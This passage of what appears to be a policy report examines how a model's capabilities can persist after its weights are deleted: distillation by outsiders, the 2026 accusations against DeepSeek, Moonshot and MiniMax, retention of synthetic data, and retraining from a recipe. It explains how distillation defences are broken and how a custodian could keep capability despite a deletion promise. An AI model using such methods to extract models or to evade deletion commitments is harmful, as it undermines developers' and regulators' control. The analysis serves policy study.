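Each of the four students reached between 79 and 91 per cent of its teacher's score. Sky-T1 was trained on 17 times as many samples as s1 and still did worse, probably because its teacher was weaker. With R1 as the teacher, increasing the number of samples from 17,000 to 800,000 added about nine points. Each problem on this test is worth more than three points, so small differences in score mean little.

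These results suggest that it is hard to keep a capability from spreading. An outsider with a good base model may need only a few thousand well-chosen answers to train it in most of a narrow skill, and a provider would struggle to notice so few among its ordinary traffic.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on strategic competition with China. In the memo, which Reuters saw and quoted in a report carried by The News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of OpenAI and other American developers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI believed the copying had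 continued throughout the previous year.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, sought reasoning on many kinds of task. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.
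- Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of tools.
- MiniMax, with over 13 million, concentrated on coding and on work that combines several tools.

Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions, which it bases on account records, technical traces and, in some cases, information from other companies. It has described this evidence but has not published the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with the three companies and supports export controls on chips.

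In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government likely knew about it. They accused Moonshot AI of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from other models.

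The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. They say that the company distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after the original R1 was released in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used it, like GPT-5, only to train a later version of R1 or V3. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also on the list, but they came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Unless DeepSeek had these three models before their public release, either the list or the period is wrong. The error may be small, but it makes the advisory weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

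### The replies

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic does not dispute this, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models. It objects to copying a competitor's model in breach of the terms of service.

DeepSeek made a narrower denial in its R1 paper. Guo and colleagues state that the company trained V3's base model, on which R1 is built, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that many of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but they say DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. The denial does not cover post-training, where a few hundred thousand samples can make a large difference.

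DeepSeek also ran an experiment that bears on the suspicion that R1's reasoning came from OpenAI. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The trained model solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME'24 problems, while Alibaba's own instruction-following version solved 7.9 per cent. Reasoning of this kind can therefore emerge without examples from a reasoning model, but the experiment can't show whether DeepSeek used such examples when it built R1.

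### Queries and gains

Evidence that a company queried a model, even millions of times, does not show how much the company's own model improved. The company might have used the answers for testing, or trained on them and gained a little or a lot. Anthropic reports the number of exchanges and what the prompts asked for, but no measurements of the resulting models. The NSA, CISA and FBI assert in their summary that distillation significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but give no figure for either.

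Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more careful claim in a memo. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he warned that foreign developers could release products that appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks for much less money. A model can match another on a few tests and still perform much worse in general use.

Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model with and without the disputed text and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models. No independent estimate appears to be public, so the open experiments are the best available guide.

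These experiments suggest that the alleged volumes were large enough to matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 150 times the number of samples used to train s1, but less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its own students. MiniMax's 13 million would be 16 times the number DeepSeek used for its students. However, exchanges are not equivalent to training samples, because a single programming task with tools can take dozens of exchanges, and a company that filters carefully will discard many of them. The students in the experiments also started with no training in long reasoning, so a developer whose model already reasons well would probably gain less from the same text, except in skills the model lacks.

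That makes Anthropic's list of targeted skills more informative than its totals. Anthropic says all three companies targeted the skills in which Claude stood out most. This is what one would expect of developers who already had good base models and wanted to fill particular gaps.

A student model may also learn the original model's skills without its restrictions. Taipei Times (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that safeguards are often lost in distillation, which could make misuse in biology and chemistry easier. Anthropic expects the same. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training text includes refusals, and someone collecting mathematics or code has no need to include any.

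### Defences at the interface

A provider can try to spot distillation, to give away less in each answer, or to make its answers less useful for training.

Distillation is hard to spot because a single query looks harmless. Anthropic therefore looks across many accounts for very large volumes of queries, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on what is most valuable for training. It has built software to flag these patterns and tightened checks on some kinds of account, and it shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies. These measures can raise an outsider's costs and interrupt a campaign. However, they did not prevent the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, and they are poorly suited to finding someone who needs only a thousand good answers.

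Providers that want to give away less usually hide the model's reasoning. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that OpenAI shows customers of its o-series models only a summary of the reasoning, and that Anthropic has done the same with Claude 4. Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities, which would give an outsider part of the soft targets. Anthropic says that both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning in writing, which suggests that they value the hidden reasoning.

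The third approach changes the answers, and the US agencies recommend it for accounts under suspicion. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested several versions of it, along with ways of giving away less information. Jiang had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 10,000 questions, applied nine defences to the answers, and trained a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each resulting set. The table shows the strongest version of each type of defence. The last column shows the score an honest customer would get from the defended teacher. The scores in the middle rows are calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

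| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Defended teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30 per cent of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Paraphrasing did not affect the student. Wrong answers hurt the honest customer far more than the student. The student's only noticeable loss was in conversation, where its score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score but had no effect on its code. Jiang suggests that code is different because a finished program already contains the logic of the solution.

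Removing the reasoning may have had such a large effect partly because of how the test was run. The teacher had already worked out its answers before the software removed the reasoning, so its score should have stayed close to 78.4 per cent. It fell to 12.6 per cent, so the software probably deleted many of the final answers too, which would have left the student training on incomplete text. The effect would probably be weaker for providers that hide the reasoning but deliver the full answer.

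Jiang also chose a student that was already good at these tasks before it was trained on the teacher's answers. A high score under a defence may therefore reflect the student's existing ability, especially for code. The test covered only one pair of models, both from the same family, and an outsider who used every answer unchanged. An outsider who made more effort would tend to weaken the defences, while a less closely related student might learn less to begin with.

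### What counts as breaking a defence

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined the assumption about effort and argue that a claim to have stopped distillation means little without a description of the outsider the defense is supposed to stop. They describe an outsider by how many queries it can make, how many different questions it has, and what the interface lets it send and see. The two numbers can differ because an outsider with few good questions can ask each of them more than once.

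The test case was antidistillation sampling, in which the provider nudges the teacher towards tokens that should make a student worse. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, answered 5,231 school mathematics questions. In the original evaluation, where the outsider asked every question once and used the answers unchanged, the method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by about 20 per cent. At the strongest settings, the student performed worse than it would have without training on the text.

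Libon and colleagues then gave the outsider slightly more freedom. Basic tidying of the collected text, which requires no extra queries, made it useful again at every setting they considered practical for a provider. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest of the five settings. An additional interface feature, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, raised its accuracy by about five more points, and with enough queries the defence then had almost no effect at any of the five settings. The defence therefore reduced the student's accuracy by 40 per cent or by only a few per cent, depending on what the researchers assumed about the outsider.

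Limiting the number of queries would not easily solve this. A defence that makes answers worse forces honest customers to repeat their questions, and a provider that wants to keep them must allow this. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the altered model, and gave the outsider the same number. At the stronger settings, which reduce quality the most, this was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

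These experiments used small models and school mathematics, and they did not include monitoring, which might have stopped the outsider before it collected all its answers. Hidden reasoning and monitoring together probably make distillation slower, more expensive and less complete. There is only weak evidence that altering the answers adds much further protection.

### The custodian's own text

Interface defences affect only what a provider sends to its customers, so they don't limit a custodian, which collects text on the provider's side of the interface. DeepSeek's experiment shows the advantages of this position. The company had R1's full reasoning, could sample as many answers per question as it wanted, and could choose which checkpoint wrote them. DeepSeek reports that producing the training text took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with about 142,000 for the reinforcement learning of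 R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero.

A developer that has promised to delete its model could generate a similar set of text in the weeks before the deadline, with every defence switched off. Strong protection at the interface is therefore evidence that a capability will spread slowly to outsiders, but not that the developer will lose it. Customers who collected a model's answers before the provider improved its defences or deleted the model still have them.

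## Keeping generated data after the model is deleted

The teacher and the student do not have to exist at the same time. A custodian can run the old model, save its outputs, delete the weights as promised, and train a new network on the saved outputs months or years later.

### Running the teacher first and the student later

Developers already run the teacher first and train the student later from its saved outputs, because this is cheaper. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) ran a 9-billion-parameter teacher over 100 billion tokens of text and saved its probabilities to disk. They then trained a 1.9-billion-parameter student from the saved values. The student averaged 38.3 on eight tests, compared with 37.7 for the same network trained without a teacher. The relative gain was only 1.6 per cent, though other settings more than doubled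 it.

*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a student model with about 3.2 billion parameters. The student learned either from a running Llama model or from that model's saved outputs, which were its 100 highest probabilities at each position. The training losses were almost identical, and each step took 18.5 seconds with the saved outputs instead of 25.9, because the teacher did not have to run. The comparison relied on training loss, which is weaker evidence than results on tests of skill.

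Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that one stored set of soft targets, the probabilities a teacher outputs, can train a whole family of students. The teacher can produce the set on cheaper machines without fast connections between them. Peng and colleagues saved the probabilities that a teacher computed during its own pretraining, which requires no extra run. The student improved, though less than with a finished teacher. A developer could therefore have soft targets stored before anyone asked it to promise to delete the model.

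### What a stock can contain

Worked solutions, like the 800,000 samples behind DeepSeek's students, are the most direct way to pass on skill in mathematics, science and programming.

Tool-use records show each command the model gave to a search engine or another program, what came back, and what the model did next. A student can learn from them when to use a tool and how to recover from an error, even if the original tool is no longer available. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes datasets of this kind that NVIDIA has published alongside reasoning data. In *It's All Training* (2026), a model with 600 million parameters that learned tool use from model-written data outperformed one of Google's specialised models, though Google's was less than half the size.

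Graded answers usually consist of two answers to the same question and a verdict on which is better. Developers use them to train a separate network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, so part of the old model's judgement remains available after its deletion. Graded answers are cheap to make. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of 105,882 graded pairs at about $1,068 in rented computing. Writing the answers cost $16, and the rest went on the judge, which generated about 12,000 tokens per pair.

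Rewritten web text consists of existing pages that a model has turned into something like encyclopaedia articles, exercises or lists of questions and answers. It is mainly useful for pretraining, which needs far more text than anyone could collect as worked solutions. Soft targets can be stored with any of this material, or with ordinary web pages, but they take up much more space than the text.

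### How large the stock would be

Take the invented developer again, with its 1 TB weights file, and suppose it keeps four billion tokens of worked solutions, about as many as DeepSeek used for its students. An 18-bit number can identify any token in a vocabulary of up to 262,144, so the text takes

4 × 10^9 × 18 ÷ 8 = 9 × 10^9 bytes, or 9 GB.

If the developer also keeps 50 probabilities at every position, each entry needs 18 bits for the token and 16 for its probability, which makes 34:

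4 × 10^9 × 50 × 34 ÷ 8 = 8.5 × 10^11 bytes, or 850 GB.

The table also includes a stock of ten trillion tokens, enough to pretrain a large network. The last column assumes that the old model generates all the text, at 10^11 FLOP per token.

| Stock | Size | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, text only | 9 GB | 0.004 per cent |
| 4 billion tokens with 50 probabilities each | 850 GB | 0.004 per cent |
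| 10 trillion tokens, text only | 22.5 TB | 10 per cent |
| 10 trillion tokens with 50 probabilities each | 2,100 TB | 10 per cent |

A generated dataset for fine-tuning is less than a hundredth of the size of the model, so an inspector searching for files as large as the weights would overlook it. A dataset for full pretraining is more than 20 times as large as the model and takes a lot of computing to produce, but its 22.5 TB of text fits on a single large hard disk.

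Soft targets can be made smaller, but simply dropping the less likely tokens distorts what the student learns. Saving every probability for a trillion tokens would take about 128,000 TB with Llama 3's vocabulary, according to Anshumann and colleagues, so developers have usually kept only the highest few. In the plumber's sentence, keeping two entries would discard "hammer". The student would learn to give "wrench" 0.881 instead of 0.867, "spanner" 0.119 instead of 0.117, and "hammer" nothing. With a real vocabulary, the probabilities of the discarded tokens add up, and the student becomes overconfident.

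Anshumann and colleagues trained a student with 300 million parameters in several ways. Its loss was 2.81 without a teacher, 2.75 with all the teacher's probabilities, and 2.87 with only the 12 highest, so using only those 12 was worse than having no teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also found that keeping only the 128 highest probabilities out of 32,768 raised the loss by 0.11.

*Sparse Logit Sampling* fixes this by sampling tokens 50 times at each position, according to the teacher's probabilities, and storing how often each came up. For the plumber's sentence, a typical record would be 43 "wrench", 6 "spanner" and 1 "hammer". Rare tokens then appear in the stored data about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply. This left about 12 different tokens to store per position, and the student's loss was 2.75, the same as when it trained on the teacher's full probabilities. At 25 bits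 per entry (18 for the token and 7 for the count), the hypothetical developer's soft targets would shrink from 850 GB to 150 GB.

### Pretraining on generated text

Fine-tuning on stored outputs requires a base model. A developer without one would have to pretrain a network, and several companies now do this partly on generated text. DatologyAI, a data company, generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models rewrite web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. An earlier NVIDIA collection has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. NVIDIA used this collection to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by five points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but by only half a point on average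 across ten tasks.

These companies mix generated text with ordinary text, and controlled experiments suggest that this helps. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewritten web pages learned no faster than models trained on the originals. When there was a lot of training data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on ordinary text. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from a few keywords gave clearly worse results.

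In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave an average of 13.77 out of 100. The table shows the results of training on rewritten text, alone or mixed in equal parts with original web pages.

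| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Mixed with original text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All the scores are low because the networks were small and trained only briefly. Networks trained on rewritten text alone did about as well as those trained on good web text. Adding original pages helped in every case, mostly on tests of common sense and everyday language.

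*It's All Training* makes a stronger claim for purely synthetic data. Its models learned only from SYNTH, a collection generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and could follow instructions and reason without any post-training. When the same 600-million-parameter network was pretrained on web text instead, it gave no valid answers, and even after post-training it was more than ten points behind the SYNTH version. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH, it scored only 10.03, far below ordinary web text. The tests differed, and a collection designed to teach instructions and reasoning may do poorly when a briefly trained network has to complete short passages. The largest SYNTH model has 13 billion parameters and uses 1 billion at a time, so these experiments don't show that a frontier model could be trained on synthetic text alone.

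The size of the rewriting model hardly matters. Niklaus and colleagues got slightly worse results with a rewriting model of 27 billion parameters (14.76) than with one of 1 billion (15.31), and larger models brought little benefit even for students with 6.2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues likewise saw no reliable gain from rewriting models above about 8 billion parameters, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that the quality of the rewriting model does not predict the quality of its text.

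Rewriting therefore seems to pass on what was already in the web page, in a form that is easier to learn from, and little of what makes the generator special. A custodian that deletes a frontier model can use a small open-weight model for rewriting afterwards. Worked solutions depend more on the generator, since students of stronger teachers generally did better in the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues. Generated text on a narrow subject can also be valuable in pretraining. Synthetic legal datasets raised the average score of one of NVIDIA's smaller models on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7. For someone worried about a particular dangerous skill, the few gigabytes of solutions and tool-use records deserve more attention than the terabytes of rewritten web pages.

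### Model collapse

A well-known objection, made by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, is that models trained on model-written text get worse. As *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises it, models gradually lose information about the real data when each generation is trained on the output of earlier models. Rare facts and phrasings are lost first, because a limited sample of text will miss some of them and the next model cannot learn what the sample lacks.

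A simple case shows how fast this happens. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them by the standard method of maximum likelihood. On average, the variance, which measures how widely the numbers spread, shrinks by a hundredth each time. After g generations it is

(1 − 1/100)^g

of the original. It falls to 37 per cent after 100 generations and eventually approaches zero, a result that *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites. After one generation, 99 per cent remains. A custodian that trains a single replacement on its old model's outputs goes through only one generation.

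Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the earlier data. When they kept the real data and added the synthetic text to it, the models did not collapse.

Later work has not settled whether accumulating data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites studies in which the error levelled off as data accumulated. It also cites one in which collapse persisted even when real and synthetic data were mixed, and another that found accumulation only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*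 (2026) considers collapse inevitable if developers use no real data.

The 0.1 per cent result is hard to reconcile with the trillions of synthetic tokens used in successful recent models, although those models might have been better still with the same amount of good human text. Kang and colleagues tested the case closest to a custodian's, a single round of training on synthetic data at a fairly large scale. They found no degradation from rewritten web text, but mixtures with model-written textbooks showed the pattern the theory predicts.

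A custodian can also avoid model collapse by mixing the generated data with real text from the original training run, which it normally still has. It can check the generated solutions and keep only the correct ones, so it need not train on a random sample of the old model's output. Collapse would be a serious obstacle for a developer that had lost all its human-written data and trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, but it can't be relied on to stop a developer from training a single replacement.

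### What a fixed stock cannot do

Once the teacher is deleted, it cannot generate new examples. If the stored data has no examples in a particular programming language, the student has to rely on what it learned from other sources. The developer must therefore guess which skills it will want before deleting the teacher, or store a great deal of text.

The student's own mistakes are harder to correct with the saved data, which is unlikely to contain the same mistakes followed by corrections. On-policy distillation would help, but *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) notes that it needs a teacher to supervise the student's attempts. The deleted model can no longer do this.

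The custodian can do some of the scoring before the model is deleted. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes an offline method in which the student writes a large set of attempts and the teacher computes its probabilities at every position in them. The student then trains on the stored probabilities by minimising reverse KL over all the positions, and no longer needs the teacher.

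The scores are specific to the mistakes of the model that made the attempts, and a different student would make different mistakes. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning a reference model on the teacher's answers. The reference model makes the attempts, the teacher scores them, and every later student starts as a copy of the reference model. The researchers also used the method for search tasks with tools.

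Part of the new model must therefore exist before the old one is deleted, and the custodian must keep another set of weights along with the data. The stored scores also become less relevant as the student improves and stops making the recorded mistakes. Any errors in the scores are permanent, which is why *Trajectory Learnability* warns that the teacher's quality matters more when its scores are reused.

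### Customer logs and published text

A developer can build up a useful stock of generated data without planning to. Suppose the invented developer's service gives two million answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each. If the developer logs them, it collects a billion tokens a day and has its 9 GB after four days. The logs may include reasoning that customers never see. They also contain rough grades, because customers complain about bad answers, repeat their questions, or use the code they were given. Records of internal tests are often more useful, since many of the questions have known answers.

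Logs are less convenient for training than data generated for that purpose. They are repetitive and full of errors and private information, and contracts or privacy rules may forbid their use. They rarely contain soft targets, which take up far more space than the text and have no use in customer service. But filtering can remove much of the poor material, and a developer has ordinary business reasons to keep the rest, such as billing, fixing faults and investigating misuse.

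Other people hold copies too. Zhao and colleagues (2024) published *WildChat*, a dataset of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Much more model-written text is on ordinary web pages. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that this text is indistinguishable from human writing and often ends up in later training sets. Such text may also carry traits of the model that no reader would notice.

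Developers can train new models on outputs that another organisation has generated and stored. NVIDIA, for example, used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 models to write questions and solutions in mathematics, science and code, and published the collection. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model trained on this collection, and states that anyone who distributes a model trained on the data must follow the licence terms of Qwen and DeepSeek. The training plan in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes about 1.6 trillion tokens from the same collection, counting repeats, or roughly 7 per cent of the total.

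Developers could keep training models on that dataset even if every copy of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 disappeared. A commitment that covered stored outputs would have to specify which customer records, test results and pieces of code the custodian must destroy, and it would not affect text that other people had already copied.

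## Training again from a retained recipe

A developer that has deleted its model and kept neither a student model nor stored outputs can still repeat the original training. It has to redo most of the computation, but very little of that work requires the old weights.

### What the recipe contains

Few developers publish a full recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, does so for its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) lists the training code, the whole pretraining corpus, tools that reproduce the exact order of the training data, the measurements logged during training, and more than 500 checkpoints. A promise to delete the weights would cover the checkpoints, but a developer could keep everything else on the list.

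A commercial recipe has more parts. The data pipeline is the set of programs that collect web pages and other text, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and mix the sources in chosen proportions. The settings include the number of layers and how strongly each batch of text changes the weights. Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are practice tasks such as repairing a faulty program on a simulated computer, and graders, which score each attempt. A grader may be a program that runs tests or another AI model.

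Records of failed attempts are also valuable, because a developer that has them needn't repeat the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Some knowledge of which ideas fail may exist only in the memories of a developer's staff.

In the invented example, the pretraining text of 33 trillion tokens takes up about 75 TB at 18 bits per token, compared with 1 TB for the weights file. Much of the text would be public web pages that the developer could collect again. The code and settings would fit on a memory stick. Environments and graders are harder to replace because specialists had to build them. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

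### Which stages need the old model

| Stage | What the developer reuses | What it needs from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Text, filters, mixing proportions | Nothing, unless the old model wrote or selected some of the text |
| Pretraining | Code, settings, order of the data | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | Questions and answers | Nothing if it stored the answers; otherwise people or another model must write them |
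| Reinforcement learning | Environments and graders | Nothing if software marks the attempts |
| Testing | Test questions | Only its recorded scores, as a target |

Pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, starts from random weights and ordinary text. The developer sets up the network as before, trains it on the data and monitors the loss. If the developer kept the logs of the original run, it can compare the two loss curves and notice problems early.

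Post-training depends more on earlier models. DeepSeek, for example, trained the final version of R1 partly on answers generated by an earlier checkpoint. If the company deleted R1 and all its checkpoints, it could still train a new model on the stored answers. If it deleted the answers too, it could rerun the first round of reinforcement learning to get a similar checkpoint, then generate new ones with it.

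A grader that is an AI model has its own weights file. If the developer made the grader by fine-tuning the old model, a promise that covers modified copies would require the developer to delete the grader as well. The developer would then have to grade with another model or train a new grader on verdicts it had stored.

### One recipe, different weights

Training involves random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the text. Software derives them from a number called the seed. Even a developer that kept the seed would rarely get exactly the same weights by repeating a large run, because thousands of chips add up numbers in a slightly different order each time and the rounding differences grow as training continues.

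*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the outcome varies by comparing ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code, settings and collection of 300 billion tokens, and only the seed differed. Models of the same size had generally consistent accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, which had sudden jumps in training loss and accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size.

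Individual answers varied much more than accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, pₑ is 0.25 and pₒ comes to 0.625, so two runs would give the same answer to only five questions in eight. These were small models that often guessed. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly must agree on at least 80 per cent of them, so more capable models should differ less.

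The largest of these runs took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and the invented developer's run took more than 13,000 times as much. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had already compared ten larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, trained with different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints are not public.

Fine-tuning adds its own variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on fine-tuning runs with identical data and settings but different seeds. The variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which doesn't account for repeated training.

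Even the same weights file can score differently from one test run to the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the widest variation on small tests such as AIME'24. A rebuilt model could therefore score ten points below the original's recorded result and still be as capable. Testers would have to repeat the tests many times, preferably with more questions, to know whether a capability had returned.

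### What outsiders have repeated

A developer that retrains its own model has the whole recipe, while outsiders have had to work from what the original developer published. Their results are therefore a rough guide to how much a recipe helps.

Ai2 released the code, data, checkpoints and logs needed to reproduce its second generation of OLMo models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The largest has 32 billion parameters and the training data totaled 6 trillion tokens, so training it took at most 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the compute for the invented developer's run. Few outsiders have a reason to pay for an exact repeat, since they can download the finished weights.

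*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, whose 32-billion-parameter base model beat other fully open models of that size by at least ten points on mathematics and code. It came within a few points of strong open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the full recipe. At this size, a public recipe therefore recovers most of the measured performance of models trained with private recipes. The gap is probably wider for frontier models, which use far more compute and more elaborate post-training.

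DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the method but kept back the training data and some implementation details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reports that other teams reached comparable performance with similar procedures and open data. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes the results of Hugging Face's Open-R1, one of the most thorough attempts, as competitive with R1's. However, the solutions in Open-R1's main mathematics dataset came from R1, so a model trained on them learned by distillation. That would not be possible if every copy of R1 and its outputs had disappeared.

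Repeating the reinforcement learning without text generated by R1 is a fairer test of the recipe. One model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 43.3 per cent on AIME'24, or 13 of the 30 problems, a record for open replications of this kind. A model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 55.5 per cent, and R1 scored 79.8. Much of the gap between the first model and R1 is probably due to the base model, because R1 has almost 100 times as many parameters.

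Outsiders also find it hard to explain the behaviour of the model they are copying. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, notes that it is difficult to tell what causes some of R1's behaviour without details of the training data. DeepSeek could look up those details in its own records.

### The rebuild-time formula

The time needed for the computation is

t = C ÷ (n × s × u),

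where C is the compute in FLOP, n the number of chips, s the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers often use for training. With 10,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation, the invented developer would need

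10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips it would need about 290 days. With 100,000 it would need three days in theory, but utilisation tends to fall as more chips have to exchange data.

This covers one successful run. The developer must also obtain the chips, prepare the data, recover from faults, and run and test the post-training. The reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero took about 142,000 GPU hours, which 10,000 chips could complete in about 14 hours if the work were divided perfectly among them. It would take longer in practice because each update has to wait until the model finishes a batch of answers, and newer models often need much more of this training. A developer with working data centres and the original team might finish in two or three months, but one that had sold its chips would first have to find others.

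### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better data, network designs and training methods. They call this algorithmic progress, even when much of the gain comes from data. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ r^t.

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table applies this range to the hypothetical developer's 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows the number of H100s needed to finish training in 29 days.

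| Fall per year | FLOP after one year | FLOP after two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100 |
| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 25 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law for the loss,

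L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

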